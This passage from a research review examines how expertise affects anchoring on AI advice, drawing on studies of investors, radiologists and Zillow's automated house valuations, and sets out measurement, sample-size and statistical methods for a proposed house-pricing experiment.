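| Movement towards the chatbot's ranking | 1.40 | 0.96 | .167 |
| Share who changed their ranking | 52.0% | 38.6% | .184 |
| Gain in confidence, on a 100-point scale | 8.8 | 4.0 | .036 |
| Feeling of having been influenced, from 1 to 7 | 5.14 | 4.29 | .006 |

People with lower expertise moved further toward the chatbot's ranking, but the difference could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they ran. The evidence is clearer that these people felt more influenced and ended up more confident in their rankings, even though the advice they followed was arbitrary. Participants rated their own expertise, which may be unreliable, and the sample contained no complete novices. The groups may also have started at different distances from the chatbot's ranking,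 and someone who already agrees with it can't move closer.

The more expert investors rated the chatbot as more ethical and sincere than the less expert investors did (5.46 against 4.75 on a scale from 0 to 7), even though they followed its advice less. Asking people how much they trust an AI therefore seems to be a poor way to predict how much they will follow it.

Another result bears on Collins's objection. The chatbot gave all participants the same evidence for its ranking, but for half of them it tied that evidence to their job, age, income or values. Of these people, 59 percent changed their ranking, compared with 35 percent of the others. The tailored advice told them nothing more about the companies, so the information in the advice alone can't easily explain the difference. But which investment suits someone depends partly on their circumstances, so some may have had good reason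 to find the tailored arguments more relevant. Expertise did not reliably change the effect of tailoring.

### Experts who reject good advice

Some studies have found that professionals give AI advice too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a study by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz, who gave radiologists an AI's probabilities for findings on chest X-rays. The AI did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists underweighted its predictions and treated them as independent of their own observations, although both came largely from the same image.

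Skill is also a poor guide to who benefits from such advice. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) analyses data on 227 radiologists who judged X-rays with and without AI predictions. An earlier analysis of 140 of them had found that how well a radiologist did alone did not consistently predict how much the AI helped. The new analysis finds that, among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy improved more. This makes sense, because a radiologist who knows when she is likely to be wrong also knows when to look to the AI, while an equally skilled one who is always sure of herself will dismiss it even when she needs it.

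The same may be true of people who only think they are experts. In the financial advice experiment in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants who saw themselves as more knowledgeable about finance accepted the AI's advice less often. They accepted more of its advice when it sometimes declined to give any (p = .016 for the difference between self-described experts and others). Perhaps an AI that acknowledges its limits seems more credible to people who believe they can spot bad advice.

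Forecasters may misuse AI advice even if they give it moderate weight on average. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made forecasts and revised them after seeing advice. They treated a personal AI and a human expert much alike, with an average weight of advice of 0.41 for the AI and 0.44 for the expert. Fitting one model to all the rounds together produced a higher weight for the AI, 0.55. Such a model counts rounds with a large gap between forecast and advice more heavily, so participants may have moved proportionally further when the AI disagreed with them more.

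An average weight of about one half on AI advice can hide mistakes in both directions. Suppose the true value is 100 and a forecaster always moves halfway to the AI's estimate. If she estimates 98 and the AI estimates 80, she ends at 89 and has relied too much on the AI. If the two estimates are swapped, she still ends at 89 but has relied too little on it. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues that found this pattern, in which people relied too much on algorithms when their own insight was more valuable and too little when it was less valuable. An expert's main advantage may therefore be the ability to tell these cases apart, which an average weight doesn't measure.

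### Automated house valuations

Estate agents already use automated valuations every day. Property Reporter's *AI property valuations fail to reflect true value, say most estate agents* (2025) describes a survey of 250 agents who use Alto, a British software platform. Of these, 78 percent relied heavily on automated valuations when pricing homes, although 73 percent did not fully trust them. More than a quarter regularly adjusted the figures, often by £10,001 to £20,000. Insufficient adjustment could occur here, but the survey can't show whether the agents adjusted by the right amount.

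Dust, Evans and colleagues, in *Reducing The Property Appraisal Bias With Decision Support Systems*, asked experienced valuers and novices to value a small office building. They found that a program that helped participants detect possible anchors reduced the anchoring effect.

The best evidence on how automated valuations affect actual prices comes from Zillow, an American property website that publishes an estimated value, called the Zestimate, for most homes. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Interactions*, recorded Zillow's pages for about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. Their main analysis covers 39,407 homes that came up for sale.

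Fu and colleagues estimated that a 1 percent higher Zestimate raises a home's asking price by 0.66 percent. On a $400,000 home, an extra $4,000 on the Zestimate would add about $2,600 to the asking price. Because features such as a good view raise both the Zestimate and the asking price, the researchers used only the variation in Zestimates that came from comparable homes in other neighbourhoods. Zillow's algorithm partly relies on these homes, some of which appear on a home's page only briefly, but sellers and their agents are unlikely to consider them. The estimate is valid only if the distant homes affect sellers solely through the Zestimate.

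Buyers also respond to Zestimates. Among homes with the same asking price, those with a Zestimate 1 percent higher after listing sold for 0.26 percent more and found a buyer in 3.9 percent fewer days. Homes with a Zestimate just above the asking price also sold faster than those with one just below it.

Sellers relied on the Zestimate most where other information was hardest to get. The effect on asking prices was 0.88 percent in Austin, where sale prices need not be public, compared with 0.64 in Boston and 0.55 in Pittsburgh. It was also stronger in neighbourhoods where homes differ more from one another. This fits the evidence from other studies that knowing typical prices weakens anchoring, but it is also sensible for sellers to rely more on an algorithm's estimate when they have little other information. The data cover homes but not their owners, so they can't show whether experienced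 sellers rely on the Zestimate less.

Zillow also uses the asking price to update the Zestimate almost as soon as a home goes on sale. In Pittsburgh, the average Zestimate rose from about $224,000 before listing to $249,000 afterwards, close to the average asking price of $252,000 (the two averages cover slightly different sets of homes). An estimate that is too high can therefore raise the asking price, which then seems to confirm the estimate and reassure buyers. The sale price then affects the Zestimates of other homes.

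This loop makes it hard to judge whether people are right to follow the estimate, because the sale price is no longer an independent measure of the home's value. Zillow reported a median error of 1.9 percent for homes on the market and 6.9 percent for other homes. Part of that difference presumably comes from the asking price, so someone who compares Zestimates with sale prices will overrate how accurate the algorithm was before the owner set that price.

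Fu and colleagues worried that such a loop could spread errors through a whole market, so they examined what happened after the American government declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. They found no sign that the Zestimate had made the initial shock persist. One likely reason is that Zillow hides Zestimates that are too uncertain. Another is that users respond less to a home's Zestimate when Zestimates for comparable homes nearby have been far from the actual prices. People who can check an algorithm against recent sales seem to learn how much weight to give it, which participants in most laboratory experiments have little chance to do.

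## How to measure expertise in experiments with AI advice

Several of the experiments on AI advice measured expertise by years in the job or by people's own ratings. A scored test would be better. Researchers also have to decide how to measure anchoring. Giving each participant a score for how easily numbers influence them, then correlating that score with what they know, rarely works because the scores are too unreliable.

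### Unreliable scores for individuals

A reliable measure ranks people in roughly the same order from one question to the next. Röseler and colleagues looked at whether some people are generally easier to anchor than others, using 41 studies from their collection of more than 50,000 anchored estimates. These studies had asked each of their 9,825 participants more than one anchoring question. People who stayed close to the anchor on one question had only a slight tendency to do so on the others, with an average correlation between questions of about 0.13.

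In the few studies with consistent scores, the consistency usually came from something other than people's susceptibility to anchoring. Someone who tends to guess high and sees only high anchors will give answers close to all of them and look very easy to anchor, even if the anchors had no effect. The highest correlation, 0.93, came from a study that asked people what they would pay for three hotels after a single anchor, which is nearly asking the same question three times.

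A weak correlation between questions need not matter if there are enough of them, because noise cancels out in an average. For k questions with an average correlation of r between them:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.13, two questions give a reliability of 0.23 and 16 give about 0.7, a common minimum. Each participant in Weber and Röseler's online quiz answered 18 questions, half with an anchor 1.8 times the true value and half with the true value divided by 1.8. The researchers left out one question because of an error in its units, and calculated four kinds of score from the rest:

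| Score | How to calculate it | Average correlation between questions in the 41 studies | Reliability in the 18-question test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | Estimate minus anchor | 0.15 | 0 |
| Absolute adjustment | Distance between estimate and anchor | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0–1 score | (Estimate − anchor) / (true value − anchor) | 0.13 | 0 |
| Restricted 0–1 score | The same, with values outside 0 to 1 moved to the nearest limit | 0.16 | 0.15 |

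The zeros stand for reliabilities that were negative. Adding questions therefore didn't help, perhaps because the questions ranged from polar bears to the lottery and people knew much more about some than others.

Anchors can strongly affect a group's estimates even when individual anchoring scores are almost useless for comparing people. Schindler, Querengässer and colleagues (2021), in *Bayes Factors show evidence against systematic relationships*, asked about 1,000 people, mostly medical students, four questions such as when Leonardo da Vinci was born. The anchoring indices ranged from 0.29 to 0.73. But how close a person stayed to the anchor on one question was barely correlated with how close they stayed on another (−0.03 to 0.10). If anchors move everyone by about the same amount, there is little difference between people to measure.

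Unreliable scores weaken correlations and can hide a real effect of expertise. A true correlation of −0.40 between knowledge and susceptibility to anchoring would appear as about −0.11 if the knowledge test had a reliability of 0.80 and the anchoring score one of 0.10. At the usual 5 percent significance level, an experiment needs about 47 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of −0.40, and about 610 for one of −0.11. Röseler (2021), in *Anchoring Effects*, combined the studies on eight traits, including intelligence and self-control, and found no evidence that any of them moderates anchoring. He thought unreliable scores were the most plausible reason.

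Comparing groups avoids most of this problem, because noise in individual answers shrinks a correlation but not the expected difference between two groups.

Measuring knowledge separately for each question also helps, because it doesn't assume that a person is equally expert at everything. Weber and Röseler asked participants whether they had known, estimated or guessed each answer. On 16 of the 18 questions, people who said they had estimated ended up about as far from the anchor as people who said they had guessed. That is weak evidence against an effect of knowledge, because participants judged their own knowledge after answering and distance from an anchor isn't the same as resistance to it. For example, people who said they had estimated the number of sugar cubes in a small bottle of cola ended up almost 17 cubes from the anchor on average. The anchors were 7 and 22 and the true number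 was 12, so many of them had gone well past the true number. Weber and Röseler also excluded answers that people said they already knew, which is reasonable in a study of susceptibility but would remove the best-informed answers from a study of expertise.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose anchors shift novices' estimates by 0.8 standard deviations and experts' by 0.4. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, the number of people needed in each cell, meaning each combination of group and anchor, is:

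people per cell = number of cells × (2.8 / size of the effect)²

To show that novices are anchored, a researcher needs two cells, novices with a high anchor and novices with a low one. Detecting an effect of 0.8 takes 24.5 people per cell, or 49 in total. To show that experts are less anchored than novices, the researcher needs four cells. Detecting a difference of 0.4 between the two groups' anchoring effects takes 196 people per cell, or 784 in total, 16 times as many.

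Extra novices can only partly make up for a shortage of experts, because they don't make the estimate of the experts' own anchoring effect more precise. Even with unlimited novices, the study needs 196 experts. With 300 experts, it needs about 570 novices.

Comparisons between small occupational groups can produce findings that don't replicate. In 1995, Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt reported that 40 servers and bartenders were worse than 80 other people at drawing the surface of the water in a tilted glass, which suggested that experience had misled them. Two years later, another team with similarly small groups found the opposite. In *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task*, Tenney, Rochford and colleagues (2026) recruited 407 people in Germany, including servers at Munich's Oktoberfest, and analysed data from 370 of them. The experienced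 and inexperienced groups differed by only 0.02 standard deviations (p = .83), compared with 0.67 in the original study.

Tenney and colleagues' task did not involve anchoring, but a study comparing anchoring between groups would need a larger sample than theirs to detect a difference of the same size. With 370 people, they had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.29 standard deviations between the two groups. If they had also divided those people between high and low anchors, the groups' anchoring would have had to differ by about 0.58 standard deviations for the same chance of detection.

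Showing each person both high and low anchors, on different questions, makes the study much cheaper. Suppose each participant prices 12 houses, six after a high number and six after a low one. Comparing the two sets removes the person's general tendency to guess high or low. If the remaining scatter is 0.8 standard deviations per answer, and people's true susceptibility varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, then the gap between a person's high and low answers has a variance of:

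0.64/6 + 0.64/6 + 0.09 = 0.30

About 30 experts and 30 novices would then be enough to detect the same difference of 0.4. But these gaps would have a reliability of only 0.09/0.30, or 0.3, as a measure of individuals. The figure of 60 people is optimistic, because it holds only if houses don't differ in how much knowledge helps and one number doesn't affect the answers to later questions.

### Testing knowledge before the advice

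In one possible experiment, estate agents and other residents of two cities use an AI to price houses in both. Each participant is local to one city and unfamiliar with the other, so the researchers can compare the same person's judgements in familiar and unfamiliar settings, as Smith and colleagues did with Americans and Indians. Before showing any advice, the researchers measure each participant's knowledge, transaction experience and familiarity separately for each city.

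The knowledge test should measure both metric and mapping knowledge. For metric knowledge, participants read descriptions of ten houses in each city and type in a price for each. Their score is the average size of the error on a logarithmic scale. Researchers should also record whether the errors go in the same direction. A person who prices every house 30 percent too high may have old prices in mind. Someone who prices half of the houses 30 percent too high and the rest equally far too low has little idea which houses are worth more.

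Researchers can measure mapping knowledge by asking participants which of two houses sold for more. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research suggesting that people find such comparisons easier than judging a single value. The comparisons also don't reveal any prices.

The test also has to be reliable. If people's errors on any two houses have a correlation of 0.25, a test with ten houses has a reliability of 0.77 and a test with five has a reliability of 0.63. Noise in the knowledge score is a bigger problem than noise in the estimates, because it makes the effect of knowledge on anchoring look smaller. With a reliability of 0.6, the effect will look only about 60 percent as large as it is.

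A knowledge test can also teach people what it is supposed to measure. In the house-pricing task in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), participants saw the actual sale price after each practice guess. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues began their experiment on New York flats with a tutorial that showed 643 participants how inaccurate their guesses were, partly to make them more open to feedback. Such practice makes sense when researchers want everyone to understand the task, but in a study of expertise it gives novices the same kind of lesson that protected students from anchors in the population experiments. It may also make novices less confident.

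The test should therefore give no feedback and use different houses from the main task. An open text box is better than a slider or a list of options, because people can infer roughly what houses cost from a slider that runs from $100,000 to $500,000. Pricing 20 houses may still lead people to think harder about prices. To check, the researchers can give a random half of participants the test after the main task and see whether anchors affect them more than those who took it first. The later group's test scores would be of little use, because they would already have seen the AI's estimates. Only a large study could rule out a modest effect of the test.

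### Counting transactions and asking about familiarity

For transaction experience, the questions should cover how many homes the person has bought, sold or valued, when they last did so, and where. Ten purchases in another state 20 years ago are no guide to local prices today. An agent may have handled 500 sales and a typical resident only one, so it makes sense to use log(count + 1) instead of the raw count. Otherwise, a few very busy agents would dominate the results, and the model would imply that people learn as much from their 500th sale as from their first.

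Tenney and colleagues' study shows why job titles aren't enough. They had to exclude 30 people from the inexperienced group who turned out to have worked in beverage service. Another 117 left the question about experience blank, probably because they thought it didn't apply to them. Asking everyone for a number, with zero as an explicit option, would have avoided the blanks. The experienced group was also very mixed, with servers' drawings off by an average of 6.4 degrees and bartenders' by 17.

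Researchers should ask about familiarity separately, because people can feel they know a city without knowing what houses cost there. Participants can rate how well they know the city and, in another question, how well they know its typical house prices. Researchers should not average these ratings with confidence in a particular estimate, as Wilson and colleagues did with ratings of knowledge. Confidence in the first estimate is still worth recording, because among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from AI.

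### What participants see

In the main task, each participant prices 16 houses, eight from each city. For each participant, the computer randomly assigns four houses each to high advice, low advice, a number labelled random, and no number. The participant gives a first estimate, sees the number if there is one, and then gives a final estimate. The houses with no number show how much people change their estimates just by looking again, which Rosbach and colleagues could not measure.

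This would take most people less than an hour, including the test. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), people made 24 house-price estimates in an average of 21 to 23 minutes.

One way to create high and low advice is to multiply or divide a real AI's estimate by 1.15. The researchers must then describe the accuracy of the numbers that participants actually see, not that of the original AI, or they will repeat the problem that Collins found in the student experiments. If the AI's own errors have a standard deviation of 10 percent, shifting its estimates by about 15 percent raises this to:

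√(10² + 15²) ≈ 18 percent

Participants should therefore read that the estimates are typically off by about 18 percent. Each person should also receive high and low advice equally often. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* similarly balanced its houses so that participants couldn't succeed by always guessing higher than the model.

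Stating the AI's true error also shows how far people should move toward its advice. If their errors are independent of the AI's, someone whose own errors have a standard deviation of 10 percent should give the advice a weight of 100/(100 + 325), or 0.24, and someone at 30 percent should give it 0.73. An expert with a weight of 0.4 would then be relying on the AI too much and a novice with a weight of 0.5 too little, although comparing the two weights alone would suggest that the expert was better at resisting bias.

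The number labelled random has to be random, or the label is a lie. Picking the AI's high or low estimate with a coin toss won't do, since both are near the house's real value. The computer should draw a price at random from the whole range in the study, and participants should know this. Comparing the two kinds of number helps to separate good use of advice from resistance to anchors:

| Experts compared with novices | Likely explanation |
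|---|---|
| Move less towards the AI's advice, but equally towards random numbers | Experts rely less on advice because they need it less, but are no better at ignoring useless numbers |
| Move less towards both | Experts have firmer beliefs about prices, which limit the pull of any number |
| Move less towards random numbers, but equally towards the AI's advice | Experts are better at telling which numbers are worth using |

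Asking for a first estimate also affects the result. Röseler and colleagues left advice experiments out of their analysis because a person's own first estimate can act as a second anchor. How far people move towards advice is a fairly reliable measure, but it captures a preference for other people's numbers over one's own, which is different from being easy to anchor. Researchers could therefore show a random half of participants the advice without asking for a first estimate. If expertise reduces anchoring in both halves, the finding doesn't depend on whether participants gave a first estimate.

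### The statistical model

A mixed model is a regression that allows each person and each house to have tendencies of their own. For the houses with AI advice, it would be:

ln(final estimate) = b₀ + b₁A + b₂K + b₃(A × K) + person + house + A × (person slope + house slope) + error

Here A is the logarithm of the multiplier the researchers applied to the AI's estimate, about 0.14 for high advice and −0.14 for low. K is the person's knowledge score for that city, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. b₁ is the anchoring index, on a logarithmic scale, for a person of average knowledge, and b₃ is the change in that index when knowledge rises by one standard deviation. Knowledge moderates anchoring if b₃ differs from zero. b₂ only measures whether knowledgeable people give higher or lower estimates in general.

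Suppose b₁ is 0.45 and b₃ is −0.10. A person one standard deviation below average in knowledge then has an index of 0.55, and a person one standard deviation above average has an index of 0.35. High advice is about 32 percent above low advice, so the less knowledgeable person's final estimates would be about 17 percent higher after high advice than after low advice, and the more knowledgeable person's would be about 10 percent higher.

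The person and house terms allow for some people guessing high and some houses being expensive. The slopes allow for advice having more effect for some people or houses than for others. Without these terms, the analysis treats every answer as independent and looks more precise than it is. For example, Guo and colleagues reported that one AI with one type of explanation reduced people's errors by 6.94 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 6.50 to 7.38. The interval is as narrow as it would be if the 840 judgements were independent, but they came from 70 people. If judgements by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the interval should be almost twice as wide.

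Ranking skill, transactions and familiarity can each enter the model like K, with their own interactions with A. Including them together shows whether, for example, buying houses protects people in a way that the knowledge test doesn't capture. But an unreliable test misses part of what people know, so if people who have bought more houses also know more, the estimated effect of purchases may include some of the effect of knowledge. The researchers should also name one interaction as the main test in advance, because with four measures of expertise and two kinds of number, at least one interaction will probably look significant by chance.

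### Problems with the weight of advice

The weight of advice can take extreme values when the first estimate is close to the advice. This is a particular problem in studies of expertise, because accurate experts usually start closer to an accurate AI's advice than novices do. Suppose someone ignores the advice, but their second answer differs from their first by about $5,000 in a random direction. If their first estimate was $50,000 from the advice, the weight is about −0.1 or 0.1, but if it was only $5,000 away, the weight is about −1 or 1.

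Moving weights outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit can make people who ignore the advice seem to use it. If such a person has weights of −1 and 1, the average is correctly 0. After the limits are applied, the weights become 0 and 1 and average 0.5, as if the person had moved halfway to the advice. Dropping rounds in which the first estimate was close to the advice avoids the largest errors, but it discards more of the experts' answers and keeps the ones on which they disagreed most with the AI.

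*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* reports two summaries. One keeps only rounds with a gap of at least five units and limits the weights to between 0 and 1. The other, a single model fitted to all rounds, does not divide by the gap, but it counts a round with a gap of 50 units 100 times as heavily as one with a gap of five. Both are valid but answer different questions, so a study should report both. The mixed model avoids the issue because it compares final estimates after high and low advice that the computer assigned at random, without dividing by the gap.

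### Scales, splits and names

Whether experts or novices appear more anchored can depend on whether estimates are measured in dollars or logarithms. Suppose novices estimate $100,000 after low advice and $120,000 after high advice, while experts estimate $200,000 and $230,000. The experts moved more in dollars ($30,000 against $20,000) but less in relative terms (15 percent against 20 percent). Logarithms suit house prices because an error of $20,000 is serious for a $100,000 house and trivial for a $2 million one. On a logarithmic scale, doubling and halving the true price are also equally large errors, whereas in percentages they are errors of 100 and 50 percent.

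Payment for accuracy should use the same scale as the error measure. Guo and colleagues measured errors in percentages but paid a bonus based on squared errors in dollars, which gave participants more reason to be careful with expensive houses.

Many studies divide participants at the median into a high group and a low group. If knowledge follows a bell curve, this weakens its correlation with anything else by about 20 percent, which reduces statistical power roughly as much as discarding a third of the sample. It also treats people just above and just below the median as if they differed as much as people at opposite extremes. In a sample of online workers, the high group may not include any experts. Schindler and colleagues describe an earlier study that split people by their openness to experience, measured with only two questions, and found that more open people were easier to anchor.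 In their own, much larger sample, they found no systematic link between anchoring and personality.

Different measures also go by nearly the same name. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, calculated an "Anchoring Index" and cited Jacowitz and Kahneman for it, but used a different formula, in which lower values mean stronger anchoring:

| Measure | Formula | Value when people copy the number |
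|---|---|---|
| Anchoring index | Gap between estimates / gap between anchors | 1 |
| Wu and colleagues' "Anchoring Index" | Distance from estimate to anchor / distance from true value to anchor | 0 |
| Guo and colleagues' "anchoring on AI" | Distance from final estimate to AI's estimate / true price | 0 |
| Weight of advice | Movement towards the advice / distance from first estimate to advice | 1 |

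Suppose the true value is 200, the anchors are 100 and 300, and people answer 110 and 290. They are strongly anchored, with an index of 0.9 on the original formula but 0.1 on Wu and colleagues'. A reader who mistook the second figure for the first would conclude that anchoring was weak.

Wu and colleagues also reported a high reliability of 0.84 for their eight questions. But each participant saw only high anchors or only low ones, and Röseler and colleagues found that such designs can make a tendency to guess high or low look like susceptibility to anchoring.

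Guo and colleagues' measure has a different weakness, which matters for experts. If someone's first estimate happens to be 2 percent from the AI's and they never change it, they will seem strongly anchored, although the AI had no influence. To tell agreement from influence, researchers need either to collect first estimates or to assign the advice at random. One of the experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) collected first estimates from people pricing flats.

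### Trying the method on public data

Researchers can try parts of this analysis on Guo and colleagues' data before recruiting anyone. Their American participants each priced 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features, and then revised all 12 prices after seeing an AI's estimates. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) reused the data in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* and report that the public file covers 437 people, 240 houses and 5,244 pairs of first and final estimates.

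The first estimates can serve as a rough knowledge test, since participants made them without help or feedback. A researcher should measure knowledge and anchoring on different houses, because an unusually bad first guess would otherwise affect both scores. For example, they could use six of each person's houses for knowledge and the other six for anchoring.

The data also contain something close to high and low anchors, though not by design. Guo and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of two AIs with almost the same average error (14.3 and 14.5 percent), so when the AIs' estimates for a house differed, chance determined who saw the higher one. Dividing the difference between the two groups' final estimates for that house by the difference between the AIs' estimates gives an anchoring index. The cleanest comparison uses only the participants who saw no explanation with the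 estimate, about 140 people, because the explanations also differed between the AIs.

The choice of whom to exclude could affect the results. Guo and colleagues dropped 16 people, leaving 421. They excluded those who never revised an estimate, gave long runs of identical answers or made extreme overestimates in both rounds. Someone who never revises may be careless, but may also be an expert who trusts their own judgement. Gao and colleagues kept all 437 in their main analysis because the exclusion rules depended partly on what people did after seeing the advice. They also measured changes as the logarithm of the final estimate divided by the first, which limits the influence of extreme answers. In one of Guo and colleagues' six groups, such answers pulled the average distance between the final estimate and the AI's up to 30 percent of the house's price, although three quarters of the distances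 were below about 25 percent.

Guo and colleagues' data can't show how professionals respond to AI advice. They chose house prices because the task needs no special knowledge, and they don't report asking participants about their experience of buying or selling. They also disguised two of the six features, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with altered values, so that one of the AIs would have information that participants lacked. An estate agent would have wanted to know both. The design removes information that experts know how to use, as did the study in which Polish valuers priced a flat in an unnamed town. A new experiment should include such information.
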